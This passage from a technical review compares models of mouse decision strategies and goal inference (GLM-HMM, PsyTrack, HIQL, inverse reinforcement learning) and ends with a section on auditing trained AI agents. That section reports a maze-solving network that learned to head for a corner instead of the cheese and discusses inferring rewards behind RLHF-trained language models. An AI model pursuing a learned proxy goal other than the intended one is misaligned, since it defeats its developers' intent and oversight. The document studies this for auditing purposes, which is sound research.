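Ashwood and colleagues compared the three-state GLM-HMM with PsyTrack by holding out a fifth of the trials within sessions, because PsyTrack can't predict a whole session that it wasn't fitted to. The GLM-HMM predicted the held-out choices substantially better for all 37 wheel mice, and it also predicted better for the other mice in the study. Roy and Jonathan Pillow worked on both models, so poor use of PsyTrack is an unlikely explanation. The difference also isn't due to PsyTrack being unable to produce lapses, since both models reproduced the example mouse's errors on easy trials.

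The researchers then ran the comparison on simulated choices. When a GLM-HMM had generated the data, the GLM-HMM won. For the drifting case they couldn't simply simulate PsyTrack, because a random walk tends to wander off to weights that no real mouse has. They used a process that pulls each weight back toward its average, m:

w_t = α × w_t−1 + (1 − α) × m + noise

With α at 0.99, for example, a weight 2 above its average is expected to be 1 above it after 69 trials. Ashwood and colleagues set α, m and the noise from PsyTrack's fits to the real mice. The two models predicted the simulated data about equally well.

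If the GLM-HMM had performed better on the mouse data only because it is more flexible, it should also have performed better on the simulated drifting data. It tied there instead, which is good evidence that this kind of drift alone did not produce the mice's choices.

The GLM-HMM's win doesn't rule out a mixture of switching and drift. Drift alone leads to a tie and switching leads to a win for the GLM-HMM, so a mouse that does both would probably also produce a win. For instance, a mouse could switch abruptly between engaged and biased states while its stimulus weight in the engaged state falls from 6 to 5 over a month. The fourth state, which split the engaged state into two with slightly different biases, could be a sign of such drift, though surplus states have other causes.

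The comparison also doesn't separate abrupt switches from recurring strategies. The GLM-HMM estimates each strategy from all the mouse's visits to it, across thousands of trials. PsyTrack must track the weights anew each time, even if the mouse keeps returning to the same left bias. The comparison could therefore favor the GLM-HMM even if the mouse slid gradually between the same three strategies, taking five or ten trials each time. The simulated drift doesn't test this, because its weights returned to a single average instead of several distinct strategies.

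A single switch contains too few choices to show how fast it was. Suppose a mouse goes left on 5% of obvious right-side patches when engaged and on 90% when left-biased. In a gradual switch, this probability might rise through 22%, 39%, 56% and 73% over four trials. But the patch would appear on the left in about half of those trials, and the mouse goes left on such trials in either state, so only about two of the four choices would be informative.

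Averaging over hundreds of switches would provide enough choices, but the result depends on how the switches are aligned. The model places each switch where the choices change most, so an average centered on those points will look abrupt even if the real changes were gradual. It would be safer to add a short, gradual transition between states to the GLM-HMM and test whether this improves its predictions of held-out choices.

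### Step-like goals

Researchers also disagree about whether goals drift or switch. Zhu and colleagues found that HIQL, in which goals switch, predicted behavior better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, in which the goals' weights drift. This was true for the simulated agent that sometimes gives up and for both groups of mice in the labyrinth. They conclude that a step function probably describes changes in natural goals better than a smooth one. But the two methods differ in other ways that can explain much of the gap.

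HIQL and dynamic inverse reinforcement learning also differ in how they infer rewards. HIQL predicted the simulated agent better even when there was only one goal, and so no switching. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their reward solver, which they think avoids approximation errors. HIQL also has a separate reward for each action at each location, while dynamic inverse reinforcement learning has only one for each location. HIQL can therefore match a wider range of policies even when the goal doesn't change.

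The effect of adding goals is better evidence for switching. For the thirsty mice, more goals improved HIQL's predictions a lot but only slightly improved those of dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, the drifting model of Ashwood and colleagues. A difference in timing might explain this. HIQL uses the choices in each run to infer when the goal changes in that run, while the drifting model gives all runs the same weights. The difference in solvers doesn't obviously explain the result.

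### How averaging hides a step

Sharing weights can make abrupt switches look smooth. Suppose five mice each make a run of seven steps. Each starts with the water goal (W) and switches once, abruptly, to the home goal (H):

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | W | W | H | H | H | H | H |
| Run B | W | W | W | H | H | H | H |
| Run C | W | W | W | W | H | H | H |
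| Run D | W | W | W | W | W | H | H |
| Run E | W | W | W | W | W | W | H |
| Share with water goal | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A model with shared weights can fit only the bottom row, which declines steadily although no mouse changed gradually. Allowing the weights to jump wouldn't help, because the best shared weights are smooth. This may be why σ had so little effect on dynamic inverse reinforcement learning in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Their simulated agent hit barriers and gave up at different times in different runs, so no value of σ could have made the shared weights follow every switch. Zhu and colleagues instead took the small effect as a sign that the method captures abrupt changes poorly.

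Sharing weights across runs also worsens predictions. Suppose that under each goal, a mouse takes the step that serves that goal with probability 0.9 and the opposite step with probability 0.1. At step 4, the best prediction from a model with shared weights is a step toward water with probability 0.58. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the mice's actual steps is 0.51, compared with 0.72 for a model that knows each run's goal. A model with separate, smoothly changing weights for each run could close much of this gap, so the gap mainly shows the benefit of allowing each run its own timing.

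The bottom row could also come from mice that change gradually. Suppose every mouse has an 80% chance of pursuing water at step 3, 60% at step 4 and so on, with an independent draw at each step. The average is the same, but some mice will pursue home at one step and water at the next. This should happen about 80 times in 200 runs, and never if each mouse switches only once. The order of choices within runs can therefore distinguish gradual change from a single switch.

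Averaging can make abrupt switches look gradual. HIQL allows only abrupt switches, but the probability of the "thirsty" goal fell gradually when Zhu and colleagues averaged it over all 200 runs.

How much this matters in the labyrinth depends on the runs. Almost all the selected runs of thirsty mice reached the port within eight steps, so their switches probably happened at similar times and sharing weights should have done less harm. That would also fit the discrete switches that Jha and colleagues saw in the drifting model's rewards. The timing probably varied more among the mice that weren't thirsty. Wang and colleagues worry that selecting runs this way distorts the natural statistics of the behavior. The selection could, for example, change how regular the switches appear.

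Better predictions did not always come with better estimates of the goals, either. For the goal of reaching the far corner of the simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues report an average error in location values of 5.58 for HIQL and 2.97 for dynamic inverse reinforcement learning with a σ of 0.1. The drifting model was therefore more accurate for this goal, even though the simulated agent switched abruptly. HIQL was more accurate for the goal of giving up.

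The current comparison shows that HIQL predicts these data better, but it is only weak evidence that mice change goals abruptly. A fair test of abruptness would use the same reward solver for both kinds of model and give every run its own timing.

### One strategy with a longer memory

A mouse might also have a single, unchanging strategy that depends on many past trials. From past trials, the GLM-HMM for the wheel task includes only the previous choice and its outcome. If a mouse leans toward whichever side was rewarded more over the last 20 trials, it will favor the left for a while after a run of rewards there. A persistent latent state can capture the effect of those older trials because it carries information forward.

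A simple bias can't explain errors on obvious patches. With a stimulus weight of 6, even a bias of −2 leaves a 98% chance of turning right for a full-contrast patch on the right. The model of apparent lapses described earlier, in which recent choices and rewards move the starting point closer to one bound, can produce larger errors. The standard formula for such a process is

P(right) = (1 − e^(−k × (1 + z))) / (1 − e^(−2k))

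Here k is the strength of the evidence, which is positive for a patch on the right, and z is the starting point, from −1 at the left bound to +1 at the right bound. When z is 0, the formula reduces to the logistic rule. If k is 6 for an obvious patch on the right, the mouse turns right 99.8% of the time when z is 0, but only 70% of the time when z is −0.8. With z at −0.8, it also gets almost every obvious patch on the left correct. A logistic rule fitted to these choices would have a strong left bias and a reduced stimulus weight, much like a biased state.

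The researchers who proposed this account of lapses tested it on 152 rats that compared clicks from two sides. Letting the starting point depend on trial history improved the BIC for 147 of them. But on average, only about 17% of the rats' lapses varied with trial history, so most lapses could have had other causes.

Response times could help distinguish the explanations. An animal that starts near the wrong bound should make errors quickly, and six rats in a second experiment did respond faster on errors than on correct trials. But in the mice that turned a wheel, the slowest responses came in the biased states. The starting point alone doesn't easily explain that, although the species and tasks differ.

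Memory is an even more natural explanation in tasks where the better option changes. Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, studied mice in a two-choice task with changing reward probabilities. They described the choices with models that accumulate evidence, choose somewhat randomly, and tend to repeat the previous choice. The mice adjusted this tendency to different environments, and the models earned nearly as much reward as an ideal observer. A mouse can therefore alternate between long and short runs on one side without a hidden change of strategy.

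The same concern applies to the three goals that Zhu and colleagues inferred from mice with two water spouts. Their model includes only three trials of history, so an inferred goal that lasts longer than that could partly reflect the effect of older rewards.

#### Letting a small network find the memory

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses a recurrent network instead of specifying the memory in advance. The network keeps a few internal numbers, updates them after each choice and reward, and uses them to predict the next choice. The update rule stays the same throughout, so the network is a single strategy with memory.

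The networks had only one to four units, so researchers can plot how their internal numbers change after each outcome. Mattar (2025) reports that the networks consistently predicted the choices of individual animals and humans better than dozens of classical cognitive models across six reward-learning tasks. Those with two to four units often performed best.

This is useful because the numbers can either change smoothly or settle near a few values. If they settled near a few values in a network fitted to a mouse, that would be evidence for discrete states from a model that doesn't assume them. But the six tasks involved learning from rewards, so the results apply more directly to the mice in the reversal task than to lapses in the wheel task.

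Memory can also consist of discrete states. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* fits finite-state controllers, in which an agent has a few internal states and moves between them based on what it observes. In its reversal task, mice chose between a port that gave water 80% of the time and one that gave it 20% of the time, and these probabilities had a 2% chance of swapping after each trial. One internal state might mean "the left port has just failed twice". In a basic GLM-HMM, the mouse instead leaves a state by chance, regardless of what has just happened.

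In *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) say that if the present state isn't enough to predict what comes next, this is a sign that the model is missing states. They point to recent studies of worms, zebrafish and mice in which Markov models became accurate once they included latent states. This is a sensible way to build a model, but extra states can stand in for almost any kind of memory. A good fit with many states is therefore weak evidence that the animal switches strategies.

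Researchers could separate the two by adding running averages of many past trials to the choice rule and checking whether latent states still improve predictions. Mohammadi and colleagues used such averages to predict transitions between states, but not choices within each state. Measurements such as pupil size also help. If pupil size predicts a mouse's errors even after the model accounts for its history of choices and rewards, memory of that history can't fully explain the errors.

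### What dwell times reveal

The time a mouse spends in each state provides another clue. In a Markov chain, the chance of leaving a state is the same on every trial. If fatigue accumulated until the mouse gave up, the chance of leaving would start low and rise. If attention drifted randomly around a threshold, many visits would be brief, because attention would often cross back soon after crossing.

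Ashwood and colleagues found that the dwell times of the wheel mice were close to those of a Markov chain, which counts somewhat against both alternatives. However, they measured dwell times from states inferred by a Markov model, which tends to smooth over very brief visits. The 90-trial limit also cut off the longest visits.

About 29% of the example mouse's sessions had no switch. The highest stay probability in its transition matrix was 0.98, which would produce such sessions at most 17% of the time. Rounding and undetected brief visits to other states could explain part of the gap, but the mouse may also have been less likely to switch on some days than on others, which would be a slow change on top of the switches.

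A hidden semi-Markov model could represent steadier states, but the modeled mouse would still jump between them. A better fit would therefore be some evidence about when the mouse switches, but not about whether the switches are abrupt.

Kumar, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Belief dynamics extraction* that animal behavior fits poorly with the exponential waiting times of a Markov process, the continuous-time equivalent of the GLM-HMM's dwell times. They developed what they call a switching semi-Markov model, in which the animal's actions also influence the transitions. They applied it to monkeys that moved between two boxes and pressed levers for food, which became available after a random wait averaging 10 or 30 seconds. Some of the inferred states matched periods when a monkey seemed to be waiting for food.

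They also fitted the model to a simulated agent that tracked how likely each box was to contain food. With an average wait of 10 seconds, that probability is 39% five seconds after the last reward, 63% after ten seconds and 86% after twenty. The agent's belief therefore rose in many small steps, but the model predicted its behavior best with fewer latent states than the agent had levels of belief. This suggests that a few discrete states can be a good summary of something that changes almost continuously.

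### Combining switches with drift

The evidence allows for both abrupt and gradual change, so the natural next step is a model that includes both. Some recent models do this partially. In the 2025 model of Mohammadi and colleagues, the probability of switching changes smoothly as a mouse warms up, but the strategies stay fixed. SWIRL, the method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, combines switching with memory of past locations, but its reward maps don't drift. PRISM's network can gradually shift its weights between goals, but each goal's rewards are fixed.

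A simple combination for the wheel task would keep the GLM-HMM's abrupt switches within each session and let the weights of every state drift from one session to the next:

w_k,session = w_k,session−1 + noise

This model becomes the GLM-HMM if there is no noise, and a version of PsyTrack in which weights change only overnight if there is only one state. Researchers could fit all three models to the same mice to see how much switching and drift each improve the predictions. Also allowing drift within sessions would be riskier, because fast enough drift can look like a switch.

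Even the simple version would need a lot of data. The example mouse spent 15% of its trials in the left-biased state, or about 14 trials per session. Fourteen choices provide very little information about four weights, so the estimated drift in that state would depend heavily on the assumed size of the noise. Drift would be much easier to detect in the engaged state, which had about 62 trials per session.

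## What behavior cannot settle about goals

Longer recordings would show more clearly how an animal's choices change over time, but even unlimited data would leave some questions about its goals unanswered, because different goals can produce exactly the same behavior. How many questions remain depends on what researchers are willing to assume about the animal.

### Many rewards for one policy

The simplest ambiguity is a constant. Suppose a mouse wanders through a maze indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, and the reward for every location rises by 1. Every path then gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total, so the best path is still the best. The mouse's choices can show that it prefers water to home, but not whether it likes being in the maze at all. (A constant does matter if trips end at the water port, because the mouse then collects it more often on longer trips.)

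Potential-based shaping changes the rewards more drastically. It gives each location s an arbitrary number Φ(s), the location's potential, and changes the reward for each move from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the tunnel from the earlier example, call the two locations between home and the port A and B. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the port, where the trip ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If A has a potential of 2 and every other location has a potential of 0, the rewards are:

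| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| home to A | 0 | 1.8 |
| A to B | 0 | −2 |
| B to port | 1 | 1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 1.8 |
| A back to home | 0 | −2 |
| stay at A | 0 | −0.2 |

The mouse makes the same choices under both columns, although the last column alone might suggest that it wants to reach A more than it wants water. A direct trip from home to the port is worth 0.81 in both, since the last column gives 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Walking to A and back home earns 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. Every path from A is worth 2 less than before, so the mouse's choice at A doesn't change.

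Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping never changes how a reward function ranks policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The ambiguity therefore does not affect predictions of the same mouse's behavior in the same tunnel. It matters when researchers interpret the rewards as what the mouse wants, or use them to predict its behavior elsewhere.

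Behavior leaves more of the reward undetermined in HIQL than in some other methods, because HIQL gives every action at every location its own reward. Each goal component in the labyrinth therefore has 127 potentials that the data can't determine. The equations that Zhu and colleagues solve at each location determine only the differences between the rewards for its actions, so how the reward for an action at the port compares with one at the entrance depends partly on a convention of the solver.

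Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning lets rewards depend only on location. If the mouse can also stay where it is, this rules out all shaping except by a constant potential, because any other potential would give staying and leaving different rewards. But this removes the ambiguity by assuming that only location matters, which is doubtful near the port, where the rewards that SWIRL inferred differed between arriving, staying and leaving.

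If rewards can change over time, so can the potentials. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* shows that researchers can pick any value for each location at each time step, and some sequence of rewards will produce the observed policy. Over 20 steps in the labyrinth, they can therefore choose 2,540 numbers freely instead of 127.

For example, if A has a potential of 5 on the second step only, moving to A on the first step earns an extra 4.5, and any action at A on the second step earns 5 less. All other rewards stay the same. A mouse that only ever wanted water would then seem to seek A on its first step, dislike being there on its second and want water on its third.

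### One goal or several

The number of goals also depends on what researchers count as part of the animal's situation. Suppose a mouse pursues water while it is thirsty and home when it isn't:

| | Reward at the port | Reward at home |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 1 | 0 |
| Not thirsty | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a reward function over locations, so the table can describe a mouse that switches between two goals. The whole table can also describe a mouse with one fixed reward function over location and thirst. A goal-switching model can always be rewritten this way. Two goal components, each with 127 rewards, contain the same 254 numbers as one reward function over 127 locations and two latent states. With the single reward function, the transition matrix describes changes in the mouse's thirst rather than its goals.

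No path through the maze can distinguish the two descriptions if both mice plan in the same way, but in practice they might plan differently. A mouse with a single goal that covers thirst would naturally anticipate that drinking will end its thirst, whereas the switching models assume that a mouse doesn't look ahead to its next goal.

Researchers can still have good reasons to prefer one description. If the switches follow something measurable, such as the time since the last drink, a single reward function that includes it is more informative, because it predicts how the mouse will behave if it drinks before entering the maze. If nothing measurable tracks the switches, adding "thirst" to the situation only renames the latent state. SWIRL, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, lies between the two descriptions because it adds recent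 locations to the situation but also keeps several goals.

An animal's behavior can change without its goal changing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine adding a yes-or-no flag to a person's situation that records whether someone has taken over the person's behavior, for instance with drugs. When the flag is on, the person may be pursuing a new goal competently, or may still have the old goal but be failing to act on it. Both accounts fit everything the person does. Similarly, a mouse that stops running to the port may no longer want water, or may still want it but be too drowsy to get it.

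### A goal for every action

Suppose a model of the labyrinth has four goal components, one for each action (stay, go left, go right and turn back). Each component gives a reward of 10 to its own action everywhere and 0 to the other three. If researchers can assign each step to any component, they can assign every left turn to the "left" component, every right turn to the "right" component and so on. The model then gives every action the animal took a probability of e^10 / (e^10 + 3), or about 0.9999.

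The fit would be just as good if the researchers had shuffled the mouse's actions or rolled a four-sided die to choose them. The model also cannot predict the mouse's next action, because researchers have to see an action before they can assign a goal. If all four goals are equally likely beforehand, each action has a probability of 25%.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a single reward function can fit any behavior yet be empty as an explanation. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the agent takes in each situation and 0 to all others, and the agent is assumed to take the action with the highest immediate reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule this out. Any explanation in terms of a goal and a way of planning must contain enough information to work out the agent's policy, meaning which action it takes in each situation. Once the policy is known, a few more lines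 of code produce the empty explanation, so the empty explanation can never be much longer than the shortest one.

#### Making switches costly

Requiring goals to persist prevents the model from fitting every path well. Suppose each of the four components has a stay probability of 0.9, and the mouse is equally likely to switch to any of the other three. A random path repeats its last action only a quarter of the time, so the model must switch components on the other three quarters of steps. It gives each action on such a path a typical probability of 0.076, well below the 0.25 from guessing uniformly at random. A water component, by contrast, can explain a whole trip to the port, including turns in both directions, without any switches.

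If researchers estimate the transition matrix from the data instead, the four components become a table of how often each action follows each of the others. This table makes predictions, but about habits rather than goals.

A stricter approach is to look for the explanation with the fewest switches. The 2025 paper *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* solves this problem exactly for an agent whose policy is known at every time step. Trying every possible set of switch times would take too long, since 50 steps allow 2^49 sets, or about 560 trillion.

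The algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. It extends the final interval as long as a single reward function can explain the policy throughout it, which it checks by solving a set of linear equations. When no single reward function works, it marks a switch and starts a new interval. No solution can have fewer switches, because none can start the final interval earlier, and the same argument applies to each interval before it. But other solutions with the same number of switches may place them later.

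In the tests, a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid changed its rewards five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches for each of ten random sets of rewards. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded runs, it needed an enormous number of them:

| Recorded runs | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
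| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

For comparison, the selected labyrinth data contained about 200 runs per group of mice. The algorithm needs so many runs because it estimates separate action probabilities for each of the 25 squares at each of the 50 steps. With fewer runs, it must allow for larger errors in these estimates, so fewer switches are enough to explain the estimates.

The algorithm never found too many switches in these tests, so its count is best read as a minimum. An agent could also switch between goals that lead to the same actions, and no method could detect such a switch from behavior.

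#### Testing goals in new places

Tying switches to observable events also makes claims about goals more testable. If a mouse usually switches its goal from water to home at the port, researchers can predict the switch before they see the mouse's next step. They can also move the port and check whether the switches move with it.

Another restriction is to use the same components for different animals and mazes. This makes it harder to tailor a reward map to one mouse's path, but it isn't enough on its own, because the "left" and "right" goals work equally well in every maze without explaining the behavior.

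The most demanding test is whether the inferred rewards predict behavior in a new setting. The researchers behind the fewest-switches algorithm ran such a test with a second method, which builds changing rewards from as few shared maps as possible. They inferred the rewards of a simulated agent in an open grid, calculated what an agent with those rewards would do in two altered grids, and compared this with the behavior of an agent that had the true rewards. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better:

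| Prediction based on | Grid with barriers | Grid with "sticky" squares |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few shared maps | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward function | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, copied unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The last row is the baseline, because copying the old policy requires no knowledge of goals. The fixed reward function did worse than copying in both grids, and dynamic inverse reinforcement learning beat copying only in the sticky one. The new method came close to the true rewards in both, but it had an advantage because the simulated agent planned exactly as the method assumes.

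### How goals lead to actions

Inferring goals from actions requires an assumption about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without one, any reward function is compatible with any policy. In the most extreme case, a mouse that runs to the water port might hate water and always choose the worst possible action. In every maze, this mouse would behave exactly like one that wants water and chooses well, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

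The first mouse is implausible, but subtler mistakes about planning are easy to make. Both HIQL and dynamic inverse reinforcement learning assume that the animal plans as if its current goal will never change.

Suppose a thirsty mouse at a junction can choose between two water ports. The left port is three steps away and six steps from home. The right port is four steps away but only one step from home. A drink is worth 10 at either port, and once the mouse has drunk, it wants to go home, which is then also worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the logistic choice rule, its choice depends on whether it foresees this switch:

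| | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats thirst as permanent | 7.3 | 6.6 | 33% |
| Foresees the switch | 7.3 + 3.9 = 11.2 | 6.6 + 5.9 = 12.5 | 79% |

Researchers who assume that the second mouse doesn't look ahead have to find another reason for its choices. They might infer that water at the right port is worth 13.1 to the mouse instead of 10, or that the mouse already wanted to go home when it reached the junction. Moving the mouse's home would reveal the mistake, because the apparent preference for the right port would then change.

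The fewest-switches algorithm assumes the opposite, that the agent knows all its future rewards. Such an agent starts preparing for a switch before it happens, so the two assumptions can lead researchers to assign different times to the same switch.

#### Reversals without a new goal

An agent's preferences can also reverse while its reward function stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with hyperbolic discounting, which seems to describe humans and other animals better than a constant discount factor. In the example, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. The reward is −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising on the next step, and 30 for enjoying the results on the step after that.

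Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 from going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who sticks to the original plan will exercise. Someone who doesn't foresee the reversal will buy the membership and then go home, and someone who does foresee it will never buy the membership. A switching model could easily describe the person who buys and then goes home as having dropped one goal for another.

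#### Wrong discount factors

The two columns of rewards in the tunnel are interchangeable only if the discount factor is exactly 0.9. If it is 0.5, a mouse with the original rewards would still go to the port, but a mouse with the shaped rewards would walk to A and stay there forever. Its total discounted reward would be −0.4 for staying and −1.5 for going on to the port. Researchers who assume the wrong discount factor can therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they lead to different behavior.

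*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, any error in the discount factor or in where actions are assumed to lead, however small, can produce an inferred reward function that is almost unrelated to the true one. In the tunnel, a discount factor of 0.89 would also make the mouse stay at A, but only if A's potential were about ten times the reward for water. Small errors have such large effects when the rewards contain large numbers that almost cancel out. A penalty on large rewards, like the one in dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, probably makes this less likely.

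A good fit can't always identify the right discount factor, because a method as flexible as HIQL can reproduce the observed policy with any discount factor.

Skalse and Abate (2022) show that the rewards researchers infer will still identify the best actions when an animal doesn't follow the Boltzmann policy exactly, as long as it takes the best action most often at every location and the researchers have the right discount factor and map of the environment. To recover the full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model must be correct in everything except its estimate of how randomly the animal chooses. Neither result helps when a mouse's most frequent action is a habit rather than the best action.

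### Biases, environments and interventions

Researchers could address these problems by building known biases into the model. For example, they could measure how mice discount delayed rewards in a task where the goal is clear, such as choosing between a small drink now and a larger one later, and then use the result in the labyrinth. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that progress requires added assumptions, but they argue that observed behavior alone cannot supply them.

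Physiology gives strong grounds for assuming that a thirsty mouse wants water, which rules out the explanation that it hates water and plans badly. Much less is known about what a mouse wants when it explores, so the "explore" components depend more heavily on how the mouse is assumed to plan.

Observing the animal in several environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about rewards. Suppose the researchers close a door between the mouse's home and A. If the mouse gets the shaped reward of 1.8 for the action of walking forward from home, it should keep pushing against the door to collect it. With the original rewards, it has no reason to push. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that observing an optimal agent in all possible environments would leave only the scale of the rewards and an added constant undetermined. But this requires knowing that the agent is optimal, because a mouse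 that hates water and always chooses the worst action would behave the same in every environment as a mouse that loves water and always chooses the best one.

Looking inside the agent may help when its behavior fits more than one goal. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would make different calculations in each case. Neural recordings could distinguish such cases in animals, provided that researchers know what the recorded activity represents.

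Interventions are often more practical. Only some of the mice in the labyrinth were thirsty, and Ashwood and colleagues inferred a high reward at the port only for those. A stronger test would be to give a thirsty mouse water in its cage partway through the night. If the water component represents a goal, its weight should then fall while its map stays the same. A mouse that runs to the port out of habit would keep going there, at least for a while.

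## Using these methods to audit trained agents

Nobody can look up what a mouse wants. Developers do choose the reward they train an AI agent on, but that reward doesn't determine what the agent will pursue. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the situations that came up, so an agent can learn a different goal if pursuing it earned just as much in those situations. It can also learn several goals and switch between them depending on the context. An auditor who looks for a single objective would then find a blend of these goals, or only the most common one.

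Models with several reward functions could help audit trained agents, but fitting them to agents that learned their own behavior remains largely untried. Researchers have inferred single reward functions from language models' answers, and have fitted latent states to the models' successes, logs and internal activity. HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM have recovered goals from simulated agents, but the researchers built those agents' policies from known goals.

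An audit of a trained agent can't treat every switch between states as a change of objective. *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* also used reinforcement learning to find how a simulated roundworm should move up a chemical gradient. Switching between two states emerged as an optimal strategy, although the worm had only one objective.

### A robot arm steered by people

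*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) applies its method to BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of a robot arm handling objects. PRISM requires a finite list of locations and actions, so the researchers used a pretrained network to turn each camera frame into a list of numbers. They sorted the frames into 2,048 clusters, which served as locations, and the arm's movements into 32 clusters, which served as actions. In a typical recording, the arm visited about eight of the 2,048 locations and returned to each several times.

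With four goal components, PRISM divided the recordings into phases the researchers call approach (or depart), grasp, carry and idle. The boundaries were sharp and consistent across objects and surroundings, although the held-out score was better with more than four components. The paper concludes that discrete goal switching seems to occur in both biological and artificial agents.

The robot data don't support the second half of that conclusion, because people steered the arm by remote control and any goals in the recordings were theirs. The four phases could also serve a single goal, such as putting a cup on a shelf, since a person has to reach for the cup and grasp it before carrying it. The experiment does show that the method can run on camera images. A natural next step would be to apply it to an arm controlled by a trained network.

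### Two destinations in a maze

A maze-solving network provides better evidence that a trained agent can have context-dependent goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of 15 networks that another group had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During this network's training, the cheese was always within a 5 × 5 area in the top right corner, so heading for the corner worked almost as well as heading for the cheese.

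When the cheese was not in the corner, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes went toward the corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time, removing more than a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps.

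The effect of straight-line distance matters because a single fixed reward function could also produce context-dependent choices. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 1 and the corner at 0.6, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the cheese is 10 steps away and the corner 15, the cheese is worth 0.35 and the corner 0.12, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the cheese is 15 steps away and the corner 8, the cheese is worth 0.21 and the corner 0.26, so it goes to the corner. But its choices would depend only on the number of steps, so the effect of straight-line distance suggests that the real network responds partly to how close the cheese looks.

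The network chooses each action from the current image of the maze alone, so it carries no internal state from one step to the next. An auditor could still fit a hidden Markov model to its moves and find persistent latent states, but these states would reflect features of the maze that the auditor had left out of the model.

Mini and colleagues also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. High numbers in 11 of these channels marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the contents of these 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action still changed in 11%, so the channels also carry some other information that affects behavior.

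Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in these grids often drew the network toward the corresponding part of the maze, but the control was only partial. On small mazes without cheese, the network took each step toward the chosen square with a typical probability of 0.65, or 0.70 when the researchers edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

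These experiments show that a representation of the cheese's position steers the network. They don't provide reward functions or show whether "cheese" and "corner" are the only destinations needed to describe its behavior. Fitting models with one, two and three goal components to the same runs could help determine how many are needed.

### Inferring the reward behind a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, trained to predict people's ratings, scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of the learned rewards as a key limitation and suggests inverse reinforcement learning as one way to examine them.

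In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained models' non-toxic answers higher than toxic answers from the models before training. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes from a text.

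The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Both slightly beat the classifier that had provided the true reward. An exact copy of the true reward would have had the same accuracy as that classifier, so the higher accuracy means that the inferred rewards differ from the reward an audit would try to recover.

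Rewards were also ambiguous in practice. Of the 60 versions of the reward function saved while fitting it for the smaller model, eight classified texts about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalized toxic text, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits their purpose. But an auditor who wants to know which reward shaped the model can't choose a version on that basis.

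They also trained the original models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training on the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%. The larger model's result is weak evidence that the inferred reward was accurate, because even training on the true reward barely changed that model.

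#### A range of possible rewards

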